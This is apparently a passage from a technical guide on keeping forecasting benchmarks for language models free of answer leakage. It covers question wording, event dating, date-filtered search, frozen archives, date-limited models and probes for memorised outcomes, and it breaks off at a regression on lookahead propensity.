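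In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a second pipeline, OpenForesight, which they built mainly to train forecasting models. Its questions ask for a short answer, such as a name, and are not multiple choice. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions from each of 248,321 articles. Each question came with background, a rule for deciding the answer and a proposed resolution date. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked the questions, chose the best one from each article and rewrote any passages that revealed the answer.

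| Stage | Questions left | Share of those written |
|---|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 | 100% |
| Keep those the second model considers valid | 295,274 | 40% |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Remove revealed answers | 150,500 | 20% |
| Drop numeric answers | 62,279 | 8% |
| Keep questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

Most questions that failed the validity check failed because the article did not clearly settle the answer. When Chandak and colleagues gave another model the source articles, it answered 95% of the final questions correctly. Dai and colleagues ran a similar check on Daily Oracle, and most models scored around 90%. These checks show that the articles contain the answers, but not whether earlier reports had already given them.

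### Hints in the wording

More than 40% of the questions that OpenForesight's second model selected contained the answer word for word, although the first model had been instructed to avoid this. The second model eliminated about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a search for exact matches removed the rest. Only 6,760 questions were removed at this stage, so most of the 60,000 or more faulty questions were reworded and kept.

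To measure the effect of the filters, Chandak and colleagues trained the same small model on three versions of the data. It became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved after training on 30,000 from which they had removed the revealed answers. It improved even more with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. They suspect that the unfiltered questions taught the model to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. The same hints in test questions would raise scores, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

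A search for exact matches cannot find a hint that never names the answer. One OpenForesight validation question asks who will give Harvard University a week to produce records on its exchange visitors. The question's background mentions that the US Secretary of State sometimes issues such orders. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, who appeared in the articles it was given. Late in training, it correctly answered Marco Rubio and explained that the background pointed to the Secretary of State. Chandak and colleagues give this as an example of how training changed the model's reasoning, but the background had already narrowed the answer to one office.

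Some questions assume that a still-uncertain event will happen. One OpenForesight question asks which new prime minister Ukraine's parliament will approve by mid-July 2025. A model forecasting in June can infer from the question that Ukraine will probably have a new prime minister within weeks. A Daily Oracle question asks where officials will report the second known human case of bird flu in the United States, which reveals that there will be a second case.

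Questions written to have the answer "no" can also give away the answer through their wording. Another Daily Oracle question asks whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's hush-money trial will be "someone other than" Michael Cohen. Few people would phrase the question that way unless they knew the witness was Cohen.

### Late reports make old events look new

Both pipelines start from an article, so a builder who uses either can repeat the mistake in the Ruiz example and date an event by a later article about it.

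Questions written from news articles often ask about something that was settled before the articles appeared, as the OpenForesight test set shows. Chandak and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from articles published between May and August 2025 and kept the 85% that a model with web search could answer. The model then searched for the earliest date on which each question could have been resolved, and the researchers removed questions resolved before May. Only 64% passed, so at least a quarter of the answerable questions were settled before the first source article appeared. The researchers checked the remaining questions by hand and kept 302.

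The dates found by this search were within a month of the pipeline's original dates for about 70% of questions. If the search was right, the original dates for the other 30% or so were off by more than a month.

Searching for every date would have cost too much for the much larger training set, so Chandak and colleagues used the article's publication date or the resolution date proposed by the model that wrote the question, whichever was earlier. The table compares this rule with two others, using the question of who will head the central bank.

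| Source article | Publication date | Earlier of the two dates | Earliest report in the event cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency story, 3 June | 3 June | 3 June | 3 June |
| Profile that gives the date of the announcement, 7 June | 7 June | 3 June | 3 June |
| Profile that only calls Ruiz "the new governor", 7 June | 7 June | 7 June | 3 June |
| Review of the year that gives no date, December | December | December | 3 June |

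The earlier-of-two rule improves on Daily Oracle's use of the publication date alone. But it usually gives the true date only if the article mentions that date. With a training cutoff of 5 June, the last two articles would still put a leaked question into the test.

The date should be that of the earliest report in the cluster that states the outcome, because a model could have learned the answer from that report or any later one. Previews don't count, since they leave the outcome open. If an outlet cited unnamed officials on 2 June as saying the ministry had already chosen Ruiz, 2 June is the cautious choice.

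A builder whose cluster may be incomplete can search for an earlier report. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) did this in *Whether Is Not When* for 256 unscheduled events in armed conflicts, such as air strikes, that people had bet on at Polymarket, a prediction market. For each event, a language model ran two independent web searches for the first report that met the market's rule for settling the bet. If the results differed, the researchers used a third search to choose between them. They dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market's record, which left 208.

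As a check, they used their dates and each bet's deadline to work out which bets on these events should have paid out. The results matched Polymarket's for 98% of the bets. But these events were prominent, and the first report of a local appointment may be harder to find.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) use one model to resolve each question and another to verify the time. When they checked a sample by hand, 96.9% of the answers were correct, and 95.7% of those also had the correct date.

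Builders also have to date the articles they give a forecaster as evidence, and for these the later date is the cautious choice. Websites can update an article without changing its displayed date, so a page that looks old may contain new facts. *LEAF*, by Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), reports that dates from an automated search matched the true date of first publication for only 61% of 500 items, and that 8.6% of the items leaked later information. After two models had to agree on each date, the match rate was 81% and the leak rate was 1.6%.

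*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses the date a crawler stored each article, because the publishers' dates in its collection ran from 1995 to 2029. Zhang and colleagues' instructions for checking the claims in a model's reasoning for leakage are to use the latest plausible date when the true one is uncertain. For the outcome of a test question, a builder should instead use the earliest plausible date.

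### New articles about old facts

A cluster of recent reports may not go back far enough to show that a fact was already known. One Daily Oracle question, written from an early 2024 article, asks how many US states the path of that April's total solar eclipse will cross. Astronomers had calculated the path many years earlier.

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in fact-checking, where benchmark builders often assume that claims published after a model's cutoff are new to it. The researchers collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025. They had six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence each model gave with the evidence in the professionals' article. They counted a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if the evidence was similar enough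 on three separate measures.

The share of such claims ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2, whose cutoff was August 2025, to 29.30% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose developer gives no cutoff. GPT-4o mini had a higher share than GPT-5.2, at 22.97%, even though its cutoff was earlier, in October 2023, so a late cutoff does not explain the high shares.

He and colleagues examined four of the claims and found two causes:

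- **The claim is about an old fact.** On 25 December 2025, fact-checkers examined a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The town was Scarborough, and it had cancelled the display in 2022.
- **Old facts together settle a new claim.** In November 2025, a claim circulated that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so a model could reject the claim without any recent news.

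The researchers then had the models check all the claims using web search. Every model scored higher on its contaminated claims than on the rest, and the difference in accuracy was statistically significant for four of the six. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, at 11.34 points (61.22 on its contaminated claims and 49.88 on the others).

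Memory may not account for the whole gap, because old facts are also easier to look up. He and colleagues found the two groups of claims similar in topic and style, but one group could still be easier to search for. Whether a set of claims is clean also depends on the choice of models. Only 154 of the 901 claims were uncontaminated for all six models on every measure.

Such claims spoil a test of how well a system finds new information. In a forecasting test, however, working out Barron Trump's age is legitimate reasoning, though a question that simple is a poor measure of forecasting skill.

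*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains only questions about facts that changed after a model's cutoff. A program selects these facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ceased to be true, such as which team a footballer plays for. It leaves out any fact whose value later changed back. The multiple-choice version includes the old value as one of the wrong options. For a question about Lionel Messi's team, for example, the correct answer is Inter Miami and the outdated one is Paris Saint-Germain. People who checked a sample found that the benchmark's answers were correct for 96.7% of simple questions and 97.3% of questions that required several steps.

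This method guards against unchanged facts better than a publication date does, but Wu and colleagues go too far in calling the result "strictly contamination-free". A database may record when a job started instead of when the news came out. If the ministry announced Ruiz's appointment on 3 June and she took office on 1 July, the program could treat her appointment as new to a model whose training data end on 5 June. The builder still needs the date of the earliest report.

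The method also works only for facts that replace an earlier value, so it leaves out one-off events such as accidents. Its answer options need checking too. The published version of the Messi question, for example, includes "Prime Minister of Romania" among the possible teams.

### What the choice of questions gives away

Even a correctly dated question with no hints in its wording can reveal its answer, because the builder chose it knowing what had happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a Daily Oracle question that asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before it happened. They estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this is subjective.

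Suppose 1,000 unusual incidents could happen in a city, each with a 1% chance. About ten happen, and the local papers report only those. A builder who writes a question from each article gets about ten questions, all with the answer "yes". A well-informed forecaster who gives each incident 1% gets a Brier score of (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98, close to the worst possible. A forecaster who notices how the builder finds questions and answers 95% every time scores 0.0025.

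News outlets also stop covering some subjects. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that closes early in 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, which turned out to be zero. But few outlets write about a closed company, so someone writing questions from later news is unlikely to ask about that revenue.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours events that happened. Writing one "yes" and one "no" question per article balances the answers, but both questions still come from the same reported event.

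The date of a test can also give away an answer. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a builder collecting resolved questions in 2025 could include this one. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed by 2025. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is "no".

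The reverse happens with questions such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. If this question has already resolved, the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, the date of the test made at least 10% of the questions trivial to answer. To prevent this, builders should include a question only if they could confirm every possible answer by the date of the test.

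To test how well such patterns predict answers overall, Paleka and colleagues trained a weak classifier on Daily Oracle's questions and answers, without any news articles. They used DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021. They split the questions by date and balanced the "yes" and "no" answers so that guessing would score 50%. The classifier got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. On the four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, it scored up to 80%.

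When the researchers generated new four-option questions with a more recent model and better instructions, the classifier still scored 55%. It scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, two platforms where people write questions before the outcomes are known.

DeBERTa is too old to have known the outcomes, so it must have learned patterns in the questions themselves, having trained on thousands of similar ones. Models without such training may not exploit these patterns. The best one that Dai and colleagues tested got only 64% of the 2024 true-or-false questions right. The risk is greatest for a forecasting model trained on questions from the same pipeline as the test.

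### Rewriting a faulty question

Rewording cannot make the question about Ruiz's appointment suitable for a model whose training data end on 5 June. The October interest-rate decision is a better subject because the bank announced it on 8 October, after the model's release on 20 September. In the table, the builder works from an article published on 12 October and wants the model to forecast as of 24 September.

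| Part | Faulty version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | By how much will the central bank cut its interest rate by 12 October? | Will the central bank raise, cut or leave unchanged its main interest rate at its meeting on 8 October? |
| Background | Inflation fell sharply in September, according to figures published on 2 October. | As of 24 September, the main rate is 4%. The next scheduled decision is on 8 October. |
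| How to decide the answer | News reports | The bank's official announcement. If it postpones the decision, the answer is "unchanged". |
| Resolution date | 12 October | 8 October |

The faulty question reveals that the bank will cut the rate. Its background includes evidence from after the as-of date, and its resolution date is four days late. The rewritten version takes its subject from the bank's calendar instead of the article, so the choice of question reveals nothing about the outcome. The tester can confirm any of the three answers on 8 October.

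For events with no scheduled date, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating a start date as well as a deadline. "Will the bank's deputy governor resign between 25 September and 31 October?" is better than "Will the bank's deputy governor resign by 31 October?", because a resignation in August would satisfy the second version.

### A checklist for each question

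- Find the earliest report that states the outcome, and check that it appeared after the boundary chosen for the model.
- Check whether older facts already settle the answer, alone or together.
- Write the question and background using only what was public on the as-of date.
- Read the question, background, answer rule and options for anything that names the answer, narrows it down or assumes that an uncertain event will happen.
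- Give a start date and a deadline, and make sure that the tester could confirm every possible answer by the day of the test.
- Choose subjects from calendars or lists that existed before the outcomes, where possible.
- For the whole set, train a weak classifier on the earlier questions and test it on the later ones without any articles. If it does much better than guessing, look for the patterns it has found.

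## Keeping later reports out of the test

Reports of an outcome can spoil even a well-written question. A model may have trained on one, or it may find one while searching for evidence. Testers can prevent this in three ways:

| Approach | Can training data include later reports? | Can searches find later reports? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test: record forecasts before the event happens | No | No | Testers must wait for the answers |
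| Date-limited model: train a model only on text up to a set date | No, if the dates are right | Yes, unless the tester also restricts searches | The models are much weaker than leading ones |
| Question from after the cutoff, with a controlled archive to search | No, if the cutoff is right | No, if the archive's dates are right | Testers must check two sets of dates |

### Live testing

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a live test with a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions. It includes only questions that have no known answer when a model submits its forecast. For comparison, experts and members of the public forecast 200 of the questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. The system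 collects new questions and answers every night.

In a live test, the models can search freely because nobody has reported the outcome yet. The tester only has to check that the answer is not already public, since a platform may leave a question open after the outcome is reported.

The main drawback is delay, and early results can mislead. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Three of them slipped as more questions resolved, and by April only one still ranked above the median, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

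Another drawback, noted in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), is that systems tested at different times answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty, but a direct comparison requires running every model on the same new questions, which is expensive if the models do a lot of research. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast when it could search and run code. At that price, one run through 1,000 questions would cost $5,850.

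Live questions also become unsafe for later models. Suppose a tester asks on 24 September about the central bank's October rate decision, and outlets report the decision on 8 October. Any model trained on text from that date or later may have learned the answer, so the tester can reuse the question only for models with earlier cutoffs. *The Corroboration Illusion*, for example, reuses 500 resolved ForecastBench questions from July 2024 to August 2025, but only with small open models whose training data ended before the forecast dates.

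### Models trained only up to a set date

A date-limited model lets testers use old events without waiting. Researchers have released several families:

- **ChronoGPT-Instruct**, by He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. It has about 1.55 billion parameters and a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024.
- **DatedGPT**, by Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*. It consists of twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.
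- **PIT**, by Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. It has 1.5 billion or 4 billion parameters and covers the same years as DatedGPT.

Yan and colleagues selected DatedGPT's training text by crawl date. A page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot describe anything that happened after the crawl. To check the cutoffs, they measured each model's perplexity on text from different times and found that the trend clearly reversed at that model's cutoff.

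Post-training is harder to control. People or recent models write most of the example answers used to train assistants, and those answers can contain later knowledge. Yan and colleagues therefore had a recent model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and simple connecting words. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule. Kelly and colleagues filtered existing examples to remove those that mentioned later events, which works only if the filter recognizes every such mention.

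Yearly cutoffs are also coarse. A model whose training data end in December has no information about the candidates for Ana Ruiz's job the following May, so it needs a search tool or background in the prompt.

A date-limited model can score above chance without any leak. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-growth quarter above a random low-growth one, so guessing scores 0.5. A version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, all after its training data ended. The researchers attribute this to general expectations about dates and eras. A tester who suspects that another model has memorized outcomes should therefore compare it with a date-limited model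 on the same questions, not with chance. Even then, the two models may differ in size and training as well as in what they have memorized.

Results from these models do not transfer directly to a frontier model (one of the most capable current models). Kelly and colleagues say that removing later text reduces performance "very little", but their largest model averaged 58.1% across seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. On a set of easy science questions, the scores were 54.4% and 81.8%. On a standard test, DatedGPT's 2024 version followed all the instructions in a prompt only 35% of the time, so it would make a poor research agent.

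The amount of leakage does not transfer to frontier models either. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good or bad for a company's share price. They first used models that were not trained on data from the headline's year, then repeated the test with the 2024 model, whose training data covered the whole period. The link between the ratings and the next day's returns was about 17% stronger for the 2024 model. A frontier model could gain more, since larger models memorize facts from fewer copies. Yan and colleagues present their models as a way to study leakage, not as replacements for frontier models.

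He et al. describe ChronoGPT-Instruct's accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how well a model can forecast without leakage. If a frontier model scores higher, we cannot tell from the bound how much of the difference is skill.

### Why searching can undo a clean cutoff

A model released on 20 September can't have been trained on reports of the October decision, but it may find one if it can search the web. Many testers try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages from before the as-of date.

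El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these date filters on resolved questions from Metaculus. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages that the filter dated before the day the question opened. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored each page for information from after that cutoff.

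| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page containing major leakage | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On 134 pages that people also scored, the model gave the same score 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Individual figures are therefore approximate, but the error is too small to change the conclusion that the filters don't reliably keep out later information.

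The researchers found four ways for later information to get through:

- **Updated pages.** For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a database first published in 2017. Its editors had added launches up to 2023.
- **Links to other articles.** A 2016 article contained nothing new itself, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which gave away the answer.
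- **Wrong dates.** One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A second check of the page's own date would not have caught this.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

Search rankings can leak answers too, because a search engine orders old pages by what is relevant today. El Lahib and colleagues note that the benchmark Bench to the Future returns only stored pages but orders them by Google's live ranking.

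Pages contained later information more often when the cutoff was older. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after a cutoff in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for a cutoff in 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 and had gpt-oss-120b answer them with different sets of pages:

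| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leakage or the answer | 0.108 |

The paper's abstract gives the last two figures as 0.24 and 0.10. The researchers chose only questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer, so these figures don't measure the average effect of a date filter. The researchers also separated the leaking pages from the rest, whereas a real system would receive a mixture. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

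### Checking what a live search returns

Some testers keep live search but check the results before the forecaster sees them. For the LEAF benchmark, Tan and colleagues kept an item only if two models agreed that it was genuine and agreed on the date it became public. In the audit of 500 items, this check raised the share with correct dates from 61% to 81% and cut the number that leaked later information from 43 to 8. Most of the remaining date errors did not cause a leak. Five of the eight leaking items were dated only one day too early, which Tan and colleagues consider unimportant for forecasts three or seven days ahead. A one-day error could matter much more with news. If an archive dated the announcement of Ruiz's appointment 2 June instead of 3 June, a forecaster working as of 2 June could read the answer.

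*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of filtering changes scores. Four models answered 300 questions without search, with search results filtered only by date, and with date-filtered results that a second model had also checked for later information. The second model did not see the question or the answer. One of the four, GLM-5, scored 45 out of 100 without search, 72 with the date filter alone and 56 with the extra check. The extra check lowered the four models' scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the highest and lowest scores among all 27 model configurations in the main benchmark.

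Leakage explains only part of that drop, because the check removed more than half of the search results, including legitimate evidence such as schedules of future events. The check also missed some leaks. In a separate audit, Ma and colleagues found later facts in 137 of 10,000 results that had passed, or 1.37%. If such results were spread evenly, a forecaster who read eight results would see at least one containing later facts about 10% of the time, though those facts might be irrelevant to the question.

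The model that checks for later reports should not have access to the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* criticizes the Agentic Time Machine system because its filter reads each question's known answer. The information the forecaster receives can then depend on the outcome it has to predict.

### Frozen archives and their dates

A frozen archive is a stored collection of documents that does not change. The forecaster can search only the documents dated before the as-of date, and testers can repeat the search later and get the same results. Many frozen archives use Common Crawl's news collection.

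The protection depends on which date the archive uses. The next table compares an article's declared publication date with the time a crawler stored it, for a forecaster predicting the October rate decision as of 24 September.

| Stored article | Filter by declared date | Filter by crawl time |
|---|---|---|
| Published 22 September, crawled the next day | Keeps fair evidence | Keeps fair evidence |
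| Published 23 September, crawled on 26 September | Keeps fair evidence | Loses fair evidence |
| Published 22 September, updated with the decision and crawled on 9 October | Reveals the answer | Removes the answer |
| Published 8 October, but a program misreads "08/10" as 10 August | Reveals the answer | Removes the answer |

Filtering by crawl time loses some evidence, but it is safer because a stored page cannot contain anything written after the crawler stored it. *The Corroboration Illusion* applies this rule to 17.4 million articles, and none of 10,000 retrieved articles broke it. This shows that the filter worked, but an article that passes can still contain the answer if the outcome was public earlier than the tester thought.

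Forecast-Dojo dates 58.6% of its 18.8 million news articles by publication date, 28.3% by modification date and the other 13.1% by crawl time. Since publication dates can be wrong, and an article may have been updated after its publication date, Ye and colleagues added two precautions. They allow no forecasts in the last two days before a prediction market closes, because reports on the closing day may reveal the outcome and time zones can make it unclear which day a report came out. They also had a language model read the most relevant articles for each event, and dropped the event if any of them appeared to leak the outcome.

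When several articles are near-copies, they keep the one with the earliest publication date. This could also cause errors, because they would keep a copy whose date is wrongly early.

Chandak and colleagues use a longer buffer and give the forecaster only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. Even without the final month's news, retrieved articles improved accuracy by 9% to 18%. But they count the month back from the recorded resolution date, which can be wrong when an outlet reports an event late. They searched for earlier dates only for their test questions. If the recorded date is more than a month late, the archive can still contain the answer, so any buffer should be measured back from the earliest report of the outcome.

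Archives also have gaps. Chandak and colleagues note that many leading news sources, including Reuters and the Associated Press, no longer let Common Crawl copy their articles. Forecast-Dojo includes only English-language articles, and only events for which a model judged the archived evidence sufficient. Because of these gaps, a forecaster may do worse with an archive than on the open web for reasons unrelated to leakage. Results on well-covered events also may not apply to obscure ones.

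### Replaying prediction markets

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit discussions instead of news. Its archive holds 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, captured when people wrote them, so later edits do not appear. For each resolved Polymarket question, a model can read only posts from before a set time, usually the day before the market closed or the last day of the archive. The researchers then compare the model's forecast with the outcome and with the market's price at that time, which serves as a human forecast based on similar information.

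They tested nine open models on 216 questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier score for eight of them, by up to 23% (from 0.234 to 0.179). It helped most with sports and awards but made entertainment forecasts worse. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one, and the models wrongly treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence.

The archive may help less than these results suggest. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the archive contained strong evidence, and they judged this partly by how well posts supported the known outcome. That could favour questions on which the archive supported the correct answer.

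A strict rule on posting times also does not prevent a leak if the event happened before the market formally closed. Ye and colleagues write that on sports and similar questions, a model that finds the right discussion "can read the answer back". Some of those discussions may have contained the result. To rule this out, a tester would have to check when each outcome was first reported.

### What an archive cannot remove

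A frozen archive does not stop a model from answering from memory. The Hindcast paper says in its abstract that the method closes both leaks, but later explains that it controls only what the model retrieves and that memory requires a different remedy, such as date-limited training. Memory was a minor concern in that experiment because all nine models came out before the period it covered. A newer model might already know the answers to the same questions, and telling it to ignore them would not reliably help.

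A model may know about test events that happened after its stated cutoff. Forecast-Dojo's test events all began and ended between March and May 2026, after the stated cutoff of every model that had one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that cutoff is 16 February. But FinCutBench, which measured models' knowledge of dated financial facts, put the end of Sol's knowledge in June, after all the test events had ended.

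Ye and colleagues also tested each model without search, so these scores depend on memory and skill but not on the archive. Sol had the best score, 0.650, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. GPT-5.5 came next with 0.698, and spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771. Sol may be the better forecaster, or it may have remembered some of the outcomes. Testing it only on events from after the measured end of its knowledge would settle this, but none of the benchmark's test events are that recent.

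## Testing a closed model for remembered outcomes

When a closed model does well on questions that should be safe from leaks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Forecast-Dojo, testers cannot search its training data for an explanation. They can instead prompt the model and check its answers for signs that it memorized the outcomes.

### Membership inference and dated text

*Membership inference* is the task of determining whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Most methods use the probabilities the model gives to the document's tokens, because training on a text raises them. The simplest method averages these probabilities over the whole document. Another, Min-K%, averages only the lowest ones (often the lowest 20%), since an unseen document should contain more tokens with very low probabilities.

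Early tests of these methods looked promising. A common test, WikiMIA, compared Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, with pages from 2023 or later, which were too recent for them to have trained on. In 2024, two papers showed that a method can do well on such comparisons by detecting the age of a text rather than whether it was in the training data.

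*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data, using open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The seen and unseen documents came from the same collection, so the two groups did not differ in age. Except on computer code, every method had an AUC below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

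In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) classified WikiMIA texts without using a language model's probabilities. They labelled a text as training data if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. This rule identified 52.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best published method identified 43.2% at the same error rate, and a classifier based only on which words occurred identified 94.7%.

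Choosing articles with close dates does not fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain certain terms, such as "GPT-4". News vocabulary changes quickly too, so a tester who compares articles from before and after a cutoff may detect only that some are newer.

A newer method works without token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide for text in the prompt. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the start of a document, have it write several continuations, and measure how much of the real ending these reproduce. On WikiMIA, the method had an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5 and worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o.

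Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge WikiMIA's date problem. They built a harder test from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, which removes most differences in topic. But the newer versions can still mention later events.

More recent evidence also points to age. In *Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026), Arunkumar and colleagues tested Min-K% on the open model OLMo-2, using US Federal Reserve documents. They checked the method by searching the model's training corpus for distinctive passages from each document. Min-K% separated short policy statements from meeting minutes well. But among documents of the same type and year, it distinguished those found in the corpus from those not found with an AUC of only 0.54, which could be due to chance.

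### Why the document is the wrong target

The model could have learned of Ana Ruiz's appointment from any report in the event cluster, so even a perfect membership test on one report would not show whether a news question about it is safe. A tester would have to check every report in the cluster, and may not have found them all.

Reworded reports make it harder to detect what a model was trained on. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the words in training documents, the detection methods classified the altered documents as unseen with high confidence. The methods can also mistake unseen documents for training data, because the two often share passages. In the study's unseen Wikipedia texts, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

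A positive result is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on a document, and a negative one is almost no evidence about whether it has seen reports of the event. Asking the model about the outcome is more useful.

### Giving only a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama-3.3-70B whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day. The prompt contained the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, but no news. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers call the combined probability of the first two answers the *lookahead propensity*, or LAP:

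LAP = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date 29 July, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

The average LAP for news about companies fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022, 0.016 in 2023 and zero in 2024, according to the slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Most of the fall came before the model's stated cutoff of December 2023, although Gao and colleagues describe a sharp fall at the cutoff. A LAP near zero therefore does not show that an event happened after the training data ended.

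A high LAP shows that a model commits to an answer, but the answer may be wrong, so testers should compare recalled answers with the true outcomes. Jia adapted this probe for HindsightBench (July 2026), replacing token probabilities with 20 sampled answers per month so that it works on closed models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a direction in about 95% of its answers about months before its cutoff, but its overall answer was right for only 50% of those months. GPT-5.5 gave a direction almost every time, and its overall answer was right for every month.

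A model may also answer "unknown" when it could have given the answer, as GPT-5 did in the FinDendro tests. Repeating the probe without that option can reveal these answers, but it also produces more guesses.

### Choosing a baseline

A model can beat chance by guessing from the date, so the baseline for such a probe should be a date-limited model. In Arunkumar and colleagues' date-only test of US economic growth over 100 quarters, seven ordinary open models had AUCs from 0.66 to 0.83, while models that could not have known most of the outcomes scored up to 0.64.

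The main baseline used a different ChronoGPT model for each year, each trained only on earlier text. It scored 0.48, and six of the seven open models did clearly better. But when the researchers compared quarters within the same year, none of the seven clearly beat chance. The models seem to have remembered which years had strong growth, but the test could not show whether they remembered particular quarters.

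In a second probe, the researchers gave models the date of a change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate and asked whether it was a rise or a cut. DatedGPT versions whose training data could not have included the outcomes still had an AUC of 0.79 on 31 changes. The researchers could not explain this, so they drew no conclusion from the probe.

For a news benchmark about events in 2026, the 2024 version of ChronoGPT could provide the baseline. Since a small model may be worse at guessing than a large one, testers should also try the large model on similar events that happened after its release.

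### Does memory affect the forecast?

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test for this, Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. For each, the model judged whether the news was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. They then used a regression to estimate how these signals related to the next day's returns:

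Return = 0.141 × signal + 0.024 × LAP + 0.162 × (signal × LAP) + other terms

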